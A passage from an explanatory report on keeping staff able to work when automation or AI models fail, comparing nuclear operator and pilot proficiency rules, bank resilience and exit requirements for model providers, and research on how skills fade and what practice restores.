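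If more than 20% of the operators or crews fail an examination, inspectors must record a performance deficiency, though the NRC does not usually treat it as a violation. If 50% or more fail, the NRC may open a wider inspection of training. It can also set the examination itself if it loses confidence in the plant's ability to do so. Inspectors see only a sample of shift records, so they could miss a lapse in a crew outside it.

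### New reactor types in 2026

Part 53, the NRC's optional set of rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Its operator rules don't set a fixed number of shifts that operators must work to stay proficient. Instead, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* section requires the plant to write a programme that keeps operators proficient and familiar with the plant's status, and that sets out how they will regain proficiency after losing it. The NRC has to approve this programme when it licenses the plant. Operators take a requalification examination at least every 24 months, and those who fail must stop licensed work until they pass a retake.

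A plant has even more discretion if it is what the NRC calls a self-reliant-mitigation facility, broadly one whose design does not rely on operators to limit an accident. The section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* lets such a plant propose how often its operators requalify. The NRC must approve the training and examination programmes, but the paragraph on keeping operators proficient does not mention approval.

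A plant-specific programme can fit the work better than a single national requirement for hours on shift. An operator whose reactor needs little attention might gain more from frequent simulated failures than from 56 quiet hours on shift. But how well this protects operators' skills now depends on the quality of each programme and of the NRC's review. An outsider cannot tell from the regulation how much practice any operator will get.

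In May 2026 the NRC proposed further rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). These would let applicants design reactors for remote or autonomous operation. One licensed operator might then oversee a fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine. That operator could spend many hours on duty but have little hands-on experience with any single reactor, so the number of shifts worked would be an even worse measure of readiness than it is now.

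### Comparing the practice floors

| | Airline pilots | Operators at existing power reactors | Individually licensed operators under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | Three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Whatever the plant's approved programme specifies |
| Tests and rehearsal | Required manual manoeuvres in training | Annual operating test, written examination, and listed events or an approved alternative | Requalification examination at least every 24 months |
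| Return after a lapse | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including an engine failure | 40 supervised hours, including a plant tour and shift handover | Steps in the plant's programme |

Pilots must perform a minimum number of actions, such as landings, while operators of existing reactors must work a minimum number of hours. A pilot who has made three recent landings has handled the controls at a demanding point in the flight, but may have done so for only minutes. Spending 56 hours on shift keeps a reactor operator familiar with the plant's current condition, but the operator may not have controlled anything by hand.

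The conditions for returning to duty differ in a similar way. A pilot has to handle an engine failure, which rebuilds skills that have faded. A reactor operator has to walk through the plant and take part in handovers, which bring their knowledge of the plant up to date. Someone returning to an office task after a model fails could need both practice and up-to-date information.

The rules also differ in how long an absence they allow. A pilot's 90 days are counted back from each flight, so a longer absence always disqualifies the pilot. An operator's count restarts each calendar quarter, so someone who worked five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and five in the last week of June would meet the minimum in both quarters despite more than five months away from the control room. Requalification training would normally fill some of that gap.

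An employer could copy either method for staff who work with a learned model, by counting cases completed without it or days spent doing the job unaided. The employer would still need a test in which the model fails, because neither count measures whether people can cope with a failure. Gan and Gan propose a minimum share of errors that staff should be able to catch without their checker, which avoids this problem because it measures performance. The employer also couldn't just copy the regulations' numbers, because neither regulation gives a reason for choosing three landings or seven shifts.

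## Continuity and exit rules for banks that depend on model providers

Financial regulators limit how long a service may be disrupted, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators set minimums for individual people, such as three landings or seven shifts. A bank can mostly choose whether to stay within those limits by using people, a second supplier or its own software. Few of the rules mention AI, so applying them to a model provider takes some interpretation.

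### From an important service to a severe test

Regulators call this approach operational resilience, and it assumes that disruptions will happen. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, explains the approach and what it expects of firms in supervisory statement SS1/21. The binding rules behind the statement gave firms until March 2025 to be able to keep disruption to their important services within set limits.

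A bank first identifies those services. Each has an identifiable user outside the bank, and its disruption could threaten the bank's own safety or the stability of the UK financial system. Fraud screening would probably not qualify, since the PRA does not want firms to list purely internal services. But if payments cannot go out without a fraud check, the check is part of the payments service and must be resilient too. The PRA gives a similar example of trades that a bank's risk managers must clear.

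The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, premises and information that each service needs, and updates the map at least once a year. For fraud screening, the map might include the model provider, the cloud company that hosts the model, and the analysts who handle whatever the model does not clear.

The bank then sets an impact tolerance, which must include a length of time and can also include a volume. For example, the bank might decide that payments must not run below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a day. The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of the disruption when they set this limit. A provider's good record therefore does not justify a looser tolerance, even though in Singh and colleagues' model a more reliable AI gives a firm less reason to keep people in practice.

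Finally, the bank tests whether it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, using paper exercises, simulations or live systems. The PRA expects more frequent tests from firms that change their operations often, which could include firms whose providers often update their models. Tests should cover the integrity of a service as well as its availability. A payments service that still runs but relies on a badly degraded fraud model could therefore be outside its tolerance. The PRA accepts that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it with data the firm cannot trust.

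The Basel Committee (2021), an international body of bank supervisors, promotes a similar approach in its principles for operational resilience. Under one of them, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Third-party dependency management (Principle 5)* (2021), banks should manage their dependence on suppliers for critical operations and assess the risks before signing a contract. The Committee deliberately wrote its later principles on suppliers to apply to any technology, so they contain no separate rules for AI.

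Australia's standard CPS 230, in force since July 2025, also makes no distinction between technologies. But it requires firms to set a minimum level of service for periods when they work by alternative means, so an Australian bank has to quantify the service it will maintain during those periods.

### What a bank must arrange with a model provider

The main EU law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The text on EUR-Lex covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT). Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, a legal briefing, includes frontier AI model providers among them. If a hosted model supports a critical or important function, the bank has duties at each stage of its relationship with the provider.

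- Before signing, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether it already relies on that provider or a closely connected one for other critical functions.
- The contract must set precise performance targets and oblige the provider to report developments that might materially affect the service. It must also provide for the return of the bank's data and for a transition period in which the provider keeps working while the bank moves elsewhere.
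- While the model is in use, the bank must test its continuity plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to the systems behind critical functions.
- Its exit plan must be sufficiently tested, and must let the bank leave without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming the service to clients.

DORA covers silent failures as well as outages. It requires European supervisors to write testing standards that account for a service's quality falling to an unacceptable level, a provider's insolvency and, where relevant, political risks in the provider's home country. Exit strategies must also allow for deteriorating quality.

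These duties help only if the bank can detect the deterioration. Contract targets for availability and speed would not reveal it, so the bank would also need an accuracy target and its own test cases. DORA requires contracts to allow termination after material changes that could alter the provider's performance, but a bank that has not measured accuracy will struggle to prove such a change.

The British equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS2/21*, does mention machine learning, listing "off-the-shelf" machine learning models and open-source software among purchases that may not count as outsourcing. A model that a bank buys and runs itself fits this description better than one that a provider operates for it every day, because outsourcing normally means a recurring or ongoing service. But a bank gains little by relying on this distinction, because if the arrangement is important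 or risky enough, the PRA expects controls as robust as those for outsourcing of equal importance.

### What counts as a substitute

The PRA has no preferred form of "stressed exit", its term for leaving a supplier in circumstances such as the supplier's insolvency. It focuses on whether the important service continues. DORA requires plans for moving the service to another provider or back in-house. A bank could therefore satisfy either set of rules by switching to a second model or returning the work to staff, provided it can show the arrangement works. American regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers also recognises a third option, discontinuing the activity.

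A bank that switches to a second model can take only some of its earlier work along, so switching is harder than copying files from one provider to another.

- Prompts are text, so the bank can copy them in minutes. But its staff adjusted the wording to suit the old model, and the new one may respond differently.
- Fine-tuning is extra training on the bank's own examples, and its results are stored in the trained model. The bank can keep the examples and use them to train a replacement, but it usually cannot take a fine-tuned model away from a provider that hosts it.
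- Validation is the evidence that a model is accurate enough for its job. The bank can reuse the test cases, but the old results tell it little about the new model. It must also reset its cut-off points, because a fraud score of 0.8 may mean something different in each model.

A bank that waits until its first model fails before validating a substitute will not have one ready when it needs it. It can validate a second model in advance, but must check that model again whenever either provider makes a significant change.

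The two models also need to be independent enough that one fault would not stop both. Even models from different developers may depend on the same cloud. A bank could instead keep an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer could not switch it off, but the bank would need the hardware and staff to run it.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that deal with AI more directly. Firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Rating reliance could draw attention to a simple model that a firm cannot do without.

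#### A return to staff

British and European rules give less detail about people than about contracts and computers. SS1/21 includes people in the map of what a service needs. Under SS2/21, firms should identify the skills they would need for a stressed exit. DORA makes training in security and digital resilience compulsory for all staff. None of these texts sets a minimum amount of practice for staff in the work that a supplier has taken over.

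The most practical advice on staffing in SS2/21 comes from a 2019 review of insurers that had outsourced policy administration. The PRA suggests that an insurer planning to take this work back consider whether it would need more staff and where they would work. It also praises contracts that let the insurer take over the supplier's employees. This is useful when the supplier's clerks do the work, because they already know the job. A model provider has no equivalent team to hand over, so a bank would have to rely on people it had kept or could hire.

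European supervisors also bar banks from becoming "empty shells" that have outsourced too much of their work. The European Banking Authority kept this rule in guidelines published in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*, but those guidelines cover only non-ICT services. They could apply to a bank that sends its document checks to another company's clerks, while DORA would apply if the bank used a hosted model for the same checks.

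### A hypothetical bank without its fraud model

In an invented example, a bank's payment system raises 20,000 fraud alerts a day. A machine learning model clears 95% of them and passes the other 1,000 to 20 analysts, who handle 50 each. If the model stops, the bank would need 400 analysts to review every alert at the same rate.

The 20 analysts can examine only 5% of the alerts, so the backlog grows by 19,000 a day. Overtime barely helps, because even if each analyst handled 75 alerts a day instead of 50, the team would examine only 7.5%.

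A substitute model would reduce the shortfall, but the number of analysts depends on the alerts it leaves behind.

| Share of alerts that the fallback clears | Alerts left each day | Analysts needed at 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (same as the normal model) | 1,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 40 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 80 |
| None (staff only) | 20,000 | 400 |

If a bank replaces a model that clears 95% of alerts with one that clears 90%, its staff will have twice as many alerts to review. An exit plan that names a second model should therefore state how many analysts the bank would need to use it.

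The figure of 400 may be too high, because it assumes that every alert takes as long as the difficult ones that analysts see now. If an analyst could handle 200 easy alerts a day, the 19,000 that the model normally clears would take 95 people. With the 20 who handle the difficult ones, the bank would need 115. But analysts who have not seen a routine alert for years may be slower at first. The bank could check by timing them on a random sample of unfiltered alerts.

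An impact tolerance can further reduce the number of analysts needed. Suppose the bank decides it can tolerate examining only a quarter of alerts for up to two days, starting with the largest payments. At the usual 50 alerts per analyst, reviewing those 5,000 alerts a day would take 100 analysts, five times the present team. The bank would also have to decide whether to hold or release the payments behind the other 15,000. Holding them all would delay payments for many honest customers, while releasing them all would let some fraud through.

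An outage leaves a backlog to clear after the model returns. If the bank kept only its 20 analysts and held every unexamined payment, a two-day outage would leave 38,000 alerts waiting. A working model would clear 95% of these and leave 1,900, which is 38 days of work for one analyst on top of the normal load. A silent fault would be worse, because the bank might need to recheck up to 19,000 cleared alerts for each day the fault went unnoticed.

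### The objection that exit is often infeasible

No bank is likely to pay 380 spare analysts to wait for an outage. Switching suppliers can also be unrealistic when many of a bank's processes depend on the current one. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* cites the compliance company Copla, which says a service can be "perfectly legal to terminate and still be operationally immovable". Copla finds that firms often assume a termination clause and a notice period are enough, but that this rarely holds when tested against a critical function. Copla has a commercial interest in the problem, but the fraud example shows how it could arise, since the bank could cancel its contract in a day and still have nobody to examine the alerts.

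The PRA's expectations allow for much of this difficulty. SS2/21 treats a stressed exit as a last resort, for disruption that a firm cannot manage otherwise. Firms should test their plans "as far as possible", and the PRA accepts that the right kind of test depends on the arrangement. Firms can also use temporary measures, such as a contract term that lets them keep using a service for a while after the contract ends. Another option is escrow, in which an independent party holds the technology and releases it if the supplier fails.

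DORA's wording is stricter, because it requires firms to ensure they can leave a provider without disruption. But how much a firm must test its exit plans depends on its size and risk, and the compulsory transition period gives it time to move.

Both regulators still expect the service to continue. The PRA holds firms to their impact tolerances whether or not they use suppliers, and is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse, but it acknowledges that a firm may need time to adapt to rapid technological change. A bank that cannot replace its fraud model quickly could plan to screen only the riskiest payments in the meantime, if that keeps the payments service within its tolerance.

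The temporary measures have limits when the supplier is a model provider. A transition period is of little use if the provider has collapsed or can no longer legally serve the bank. Escrow would require the provider to deposit the trained model, and the bank would need suitable computers and engineers to run it. Both measures only give the bank time to find a substitute, so one must still be available.

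The European Central Bank's supervisory priorities for 2027–29 include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. The review will consider whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier can no longer provide its service.

### Which providers regulators oversee directly

A bank's exit plan may also fail if every other customer of the same provider tries to leave at the same time. Regulators in the EU and UK have therefore begun to supervise some suppliers directly.

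Disruption at outside companies is already common. National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major incidents across the EU financial sector in 2025. The main causes were system failures and external events, including those that began at ICT suppliers. Many incidents had little direct effect on clients, and the published totals do not show how many involved machine-learning models.

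In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named their first critical providers, 19 companies including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They started with the registers of contracts that DORA requires financial firms to keep, then assessed how many firms depend on each provider, what it does for them and how hard it would be to replace.

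No company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list in December 2026, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable.

The UK's list is shorter. The Treasury designated companies belonging to Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle from 13 July 2026, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury may add more companies to the list.

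The lists include Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. But British regulators oversee only the systemic services that a designated company provides to the financial sector, so Google Cloud's designation does not by itself show that they are examining Google's Gemini models.

Direct oversight may make a shared provider less likely to fail, but it does not give a bank a substitute if the provider does fail. The UK Government says that financial firms remain responsible for risks from their suppliers. In a July 2026 statement on frontier AI, European supervisors asked financial firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage cyber risks. Mondaq notes that the statement places no new legal duties on AI providers.

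### What the AI Act adds for credit scoring

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Its high-risk duties would therefore cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not the fraud model in the example above. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

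Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. These plans are technical safeguards within the system. A backup server would keep producing scores, but it would not help a loan officer decide an application without a score.

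Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to believe that the system presents a serious enough risk.

These articles protect people's power to intervene more clearly than their ability to do the work themselves afterwards. A loan officer may know how the credit model works, recognise a suspicious score and have the authority to reject it, yet not have assessed an application from the original documents in three years. The Act requires her to be competent to oversee the model, but it sets no minimum amount of unaided work and no test of whether she could assess applications without it.

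A bank could postpone loan decisions for an afternoon without much harm, but if the model stayed off for a month, the bank would need officers who could assess applications themselves. It could check their skill in advance by giving them a sample of old applications with the model's score hidden and comparing their decisions with those of a panel of experienced lenders.

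## Experiments on how skills fade and what practice restores

Minimum practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators are based on the assumption that skills fade without use, but the regulations do not specify how fast. Psychologists have studied this since the early twentieth century, mostly by training people in a task and testing them again after a break. These experiments measure skill decay directly, but often over days or weeks and on artificial tasks. Studies of working pilots cover a real job and long careers, but the pilots they compare also differ in ways other than how much they practise.

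### How much people lose without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles. In the typical experiment, researchers trained a group to a set standard, tested it, and tested it again after a break in which nobody used the skill. Arthur and colleagues converted each result to an effect size:

d = (average score after the break − average score after training) / standard deviation

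A negative d means that skill declined. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1 standard deviation puts the average person below about 84% of people fresh from training. It does not measure the percentage of skill lost. The article is unclear about this when it describes a loss of 1.4 as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. A loss of that size puts the average person below about 92% of people fresh from training.

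The table gives the average loss for the 178 results in the main analysis.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

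Losses tended to be larger after longer breaks, but the increase is far from steady. People appear to lose less in one to three months than in a week, which is hard to believe of any single skill. Each row pools different tasks, so some of the variation between rows probably comes from differences in the tasks. Half of the results come from breaks of one to seven days, and only three from breaks of more than a year.

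Skills from workplace training may fade less than these figures imply, since 88% of the results behind them come from laboratory studies. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results from training relevant to organisations and found an average loss of 0.38. For breaks longer than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, again with no clear linear relationship to the length of the break.

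A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It treats time as continuous and includes more studies with long breaks. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

The analysis covers only skills that involve movement, so an office cannot simply adopt 6.5 months as its interval for refresher training. Much of the work that learned models take over, such as assessing a claim, has no significant physical component. The dissertation behind the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), excludes tasks in which people only speak or answer multiple-choice questions. It would include inserting a breathing tube, for example,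 but not explaining how to do it.

### Why thinking skills fade faster

In Arthur and colleagues' analysis, performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which require strength or coordination, and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which require problem-solving and decisions. It fell by only 0.32 when researchers measured speed, but by 1.00 when they measured accuracy. A payroll clerk who returns to manual work might therefore keep close to her old pace but make more mistakes, and her employer would miss the decline by timing her without checking her payslips.

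Trainees often reach a perfect score before they have mastered a skill, so a trainer who stops at the first perfect score may leave the skill fragile.

The reason for the gap between physical and cognitive tasks is less settled. Some researchers had predicted the opposite, because people can rehearse a mental task in their heads more effectively than a physical one. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed during the break, so their figures may overstate the loss for someone who keeps thinking through cases. Measurement may also explain part of the gap, because speed holds up better, and researchers measured it in 28% of the physical results but only 13% of the cognitive ones.

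An early flying experiment found the same pattern within a single job. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and then retested them. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the trainees could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

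### Sixteen pilots without their usual aids

Airline pilots rarely go four months without flying, but automation does much of the work when they fly. In theory, they could keep their thinking skills by following what it does. Casner and colleagues tested how well pilots could manage without the automation.

Sixteen volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for U.S. airlines spent most of a day in a simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different combinations of the autopilot and the flight director. A copilot working for the researchers followed their orders but gave no hints.

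The pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids off. Each pilot had three speed targets on the arrival, for a total of 48. Pilots missed 4 of them by more than 10 knots on autopilot, 11 when steering by the flight director and 7 with neither aid. These differences were not statistically significant. During the busier aborted landings, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

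The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the route and supplies a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a method all of them had learned but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots never set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading after aborting the landing. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Casner told Inside Science that pilots had to build and update a picture of the flight in their heads, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

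The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify such faults. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. In a third of the failures, every airspeed display gave false readings, a problem similar to the one on Air France Flight 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the group had no more than two stall warnings before resolving the problem, while the other half had between 4 and 13.

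#### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when flying by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (correlation 0.76).

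Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation gradually lose the thinking skills they would need without it. But people who concentrate well may simply be better at navigation, whatever their habits. The researchers had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group, so they could not measure a decline. ACT ARC overstated the result when it cited the study as concluding that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced".

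### Recent practice and precise flying

Other simulator studies tested whether pilots who fly by hand more often do it better. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, assessed pilots in level flight, on an instrument approach and during an aborted landing. An examiner judged that a significant proportion flew poorly. Pilots with more recent manual practice did better, especially at holding the right airspeed, and long-term manual experience mattered less.

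Ebbatson also analysed how often and how strongly pilots moved the controls. Two pilots can follow the same path even if one makes a few smooth movements and the other constantly corrects small errors. Scored only on the path, they would appear equally skilled. In a 2010 journal article, Ebbatson and three colleagues reported that pilots' very recent flying experience was related to how they handled the controls.

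*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues at two universities in Germany, compared groups with very different amounts of practice. It tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers from a large European airline. The airline scheduled randomly selected pilots, with two volunteers replacing captains who were ill. Random selection avoided a weakness of volunteer studies, which tend to attract pilots who are confident in their skills.

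Each pilot aborted one landing, lost the autopilot and flight director, and then had to land by hand. The researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the radio beams that mark the approach path. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limits set for pilots' licences.

The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. At that rate a captain would make about ten landings in 90 days, well above the American minimum of three. A group of pilots can therefore easily meet a recency requirement even when a quarter of them cannot fly this approach accurately enough.

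But the captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a heavier aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann addressed part of this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which covers 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, so they could compare pilots of the same rank. The fleet predicted accuracy best, with long-haul pilots flying less precisely. Recent practice was a stronger predictor than total flying hours or time since flight school.

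All three studies found an association with recent practice, but none of the researchers assigned pilots to practise more or less. Long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in fatigue, aircraft or reasons for choosing the route. Pilots who already fly well by hand may also choose to do it more often, which would produce a link with practice even if practice had no effect. An experiment could randomly assign some pilots to extra hand-flying and test every pilot some months later. Practice probably helps, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

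The results also seem to conflict with Casner and colleagues' conclusion that hand control survives well. The teams' different standards may explain much of the difference. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a course indicator moving to the end of its scale, and called the pilots' smaller lapses rustiness. Haslbeck and colleagues measured smaller deviations continuously. A long-haul pilot could be rusty by Haslbeck's measure and still make few errors by Casner's.

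In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues add that the pilots had overrated their own skills. An organisation that asks staff whether they could work without an AI model should therefore also test them.

### What practice restores

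Trainers can try to slow skill decay by continuing initial training after trainees first get a task right. For example, someone who needs ten attempts to reach a set standard might do five more. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who trained longer to take apart and reassemble a machine gun lost less of the skill. They also cite an earlier pooled analysis that found a moderate benefit from extra training. Their own data showed little effect, but only 30 results included the amount of extra training, and the amounts varied little.

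People may also lose more of a skill when the test conditions differ from those in training. Their performance fell by 0.94 standard deviations when researchers retested them in the same place and in the same way, but by 2.07 when something changed. Only four results involved a change, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Even so, employers have a reason to hold fallback drills with the screens, forms and phone lines that staff would have during a real outage.

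Refresher training has mixed results. Tatel cites military research in which soldiers' knowledge of procedures, such as operating a tank gunner's position, declined without practice, and simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. Wang found that skill loss varied with whether trainees had an intervention after training to prevent it. Gan and Gan report that a 2020 review of safety-critical jobs by Vlasblom and colleagues found that retention depended on initial training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task.

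A refresher also has to cover the right skill. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. These seven handled the three failures no better than the other nine. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases but not how to diagnose an unfamiliar one.

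Casner and colleagues recommend different practice for different skills. Occasionally flying without the flight director should help pilots keep scanning their instruments well, if they mastered the skill originally. Navigation and fault-finding need more frequent practice, and the researchers cite evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain these skills. Computer-based practice would also suit office work, where staff could practise on stored cases at their desks. The study did not compare practice schedules, so it gives no recommended interval between sessions.

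Briefly returning an automated task to people can restore their attention without retraining. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a 1996 experiment, *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand, and had to notice when the automatic system monitoring the engines failed.

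During the first 40 minutes with the automation, all groups detected few of its failures. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before handing the task back. Over the remaining 40 minutes or so, they detected significantly more failures than people whose engine monitoring had stayed automated. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift, at least as a way to keep people alert. It does not show that ten minutes would preserve a skill over months, because the participants had only just learned the task.

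An office could apply the idea by switching off a claims model for part of a morning. The supervisor would have to read the current cases and might then watch the model more closely in the afternoon. She would probably also need regular unaided practice with difficult claims to preserve her ability to decide them.

### Experiments with generative AI

Experiments with generative AI have mostly involved people who were still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints written by teachers, or only their usual books and notes.

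Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. Students with the hint-giving version did far better than the control group during practice and about as well on the exam. Giving hints instead of answers seems to have prevented most of the harm, though it did not make the students better at unaided mathematics.

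Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior programmers learning an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group finished slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, a skill programmers would need if a model left faulty code behind.

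Within the AI group, participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to learn more than those who delegated the work to it. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more motivated programmers may simply have asked better questions. Learners may also struggle to limit how much help they ask for. Singh and colleagues cite research in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm.

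Both experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so they provide stronger causal evidence than the comparisons of pilots. But the students had not yet mastered the mathematics and the programmers did not know the library, so the experiments measure never-skilling rather than the loss of existing skills. Singh and colleagues cite both experiments beside the colonoscopy study as evidence that reliance on AI weakens human skill. Gan and Gan more carefully treat Shen and Tamkin's result as evidence about learning, which gives no estimate of long-term decline.

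The harm to learners also depends on the design of the tool and the course. The chatbot that gave hints did not clearly lower exam scores, and the pooled studies of classroom calculators mentioned earlier found benefits. An employer could similarly let a trainee attempt a case before seeing the model's answer, then test the trainee without the model.

### From short experiments to years of use

A short experiment can show that a period without practice caused a loss, or that a tool changed what people learned, but not how the effect develops over years. The 2025 analysis cannot simply be extended over years either. At a constant 0.08 standard deviations a month, the loss would reach almost 2.9 standard deviations after three years. Tatel estimates that people lose their initial gains within one to two and a half years, so the decline must level off at some point, or trained people would become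 worse than beginners.

In most decay experiments, people also stop practicing completely. An office worker who reviews a model's output still sees cases and may correct some of them, which could slow the loss of skill. The pilots' navigation errors suggest that watching is not always enough to maintain a skill.

Tests can overstate how well people would perform in a real takeover. Volunteers in a simulator know they are being assessed and may expect a failure. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay*, people also relearn during a retest, so an average over several attempts can hide how poor the first one was. During an outage, the first attempt may be on a real payment or patient.

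Years of earlier experience might protect experts' skills better than these experiments suggest, but Bainbridge warned that the next generation may not have that experience. Every pilot in Casner and colleagues' study had practised extensively without an autopilot or flight director during initial training. The researchers warn that their reassuring result on hand control may not hold if future pilots receive less of that training.

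## Simulator training and tests of reactor crews

Reactor crews rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face at work. They train in a full-scope simulator, a full-size copy of their control room connected to a computer model of the plant. Researchers use similar simulators to study crews whose instruments give false readings. These crews face much the same problem as an office whose AI model fails without any obvious sign.

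### Why every plant has a simulator

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Alarms went off, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and about 40% of the fuel melted before they restored it. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Joe and colleagues, 2022) describes how poorly simulators prepared operators at the time. Few plants had a simulator, and many simulators were too generic. Trainees practised in control rooms that did not match their own, with instructors who did not know their plant, and seldom rehearsed abnormal events.

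After the accident, the NRC made simulated emergencies a standard part of training and put more emphasis on teamwork. Every plant had to have a simulator, and trainees had to pass an examination in one to get a licence.

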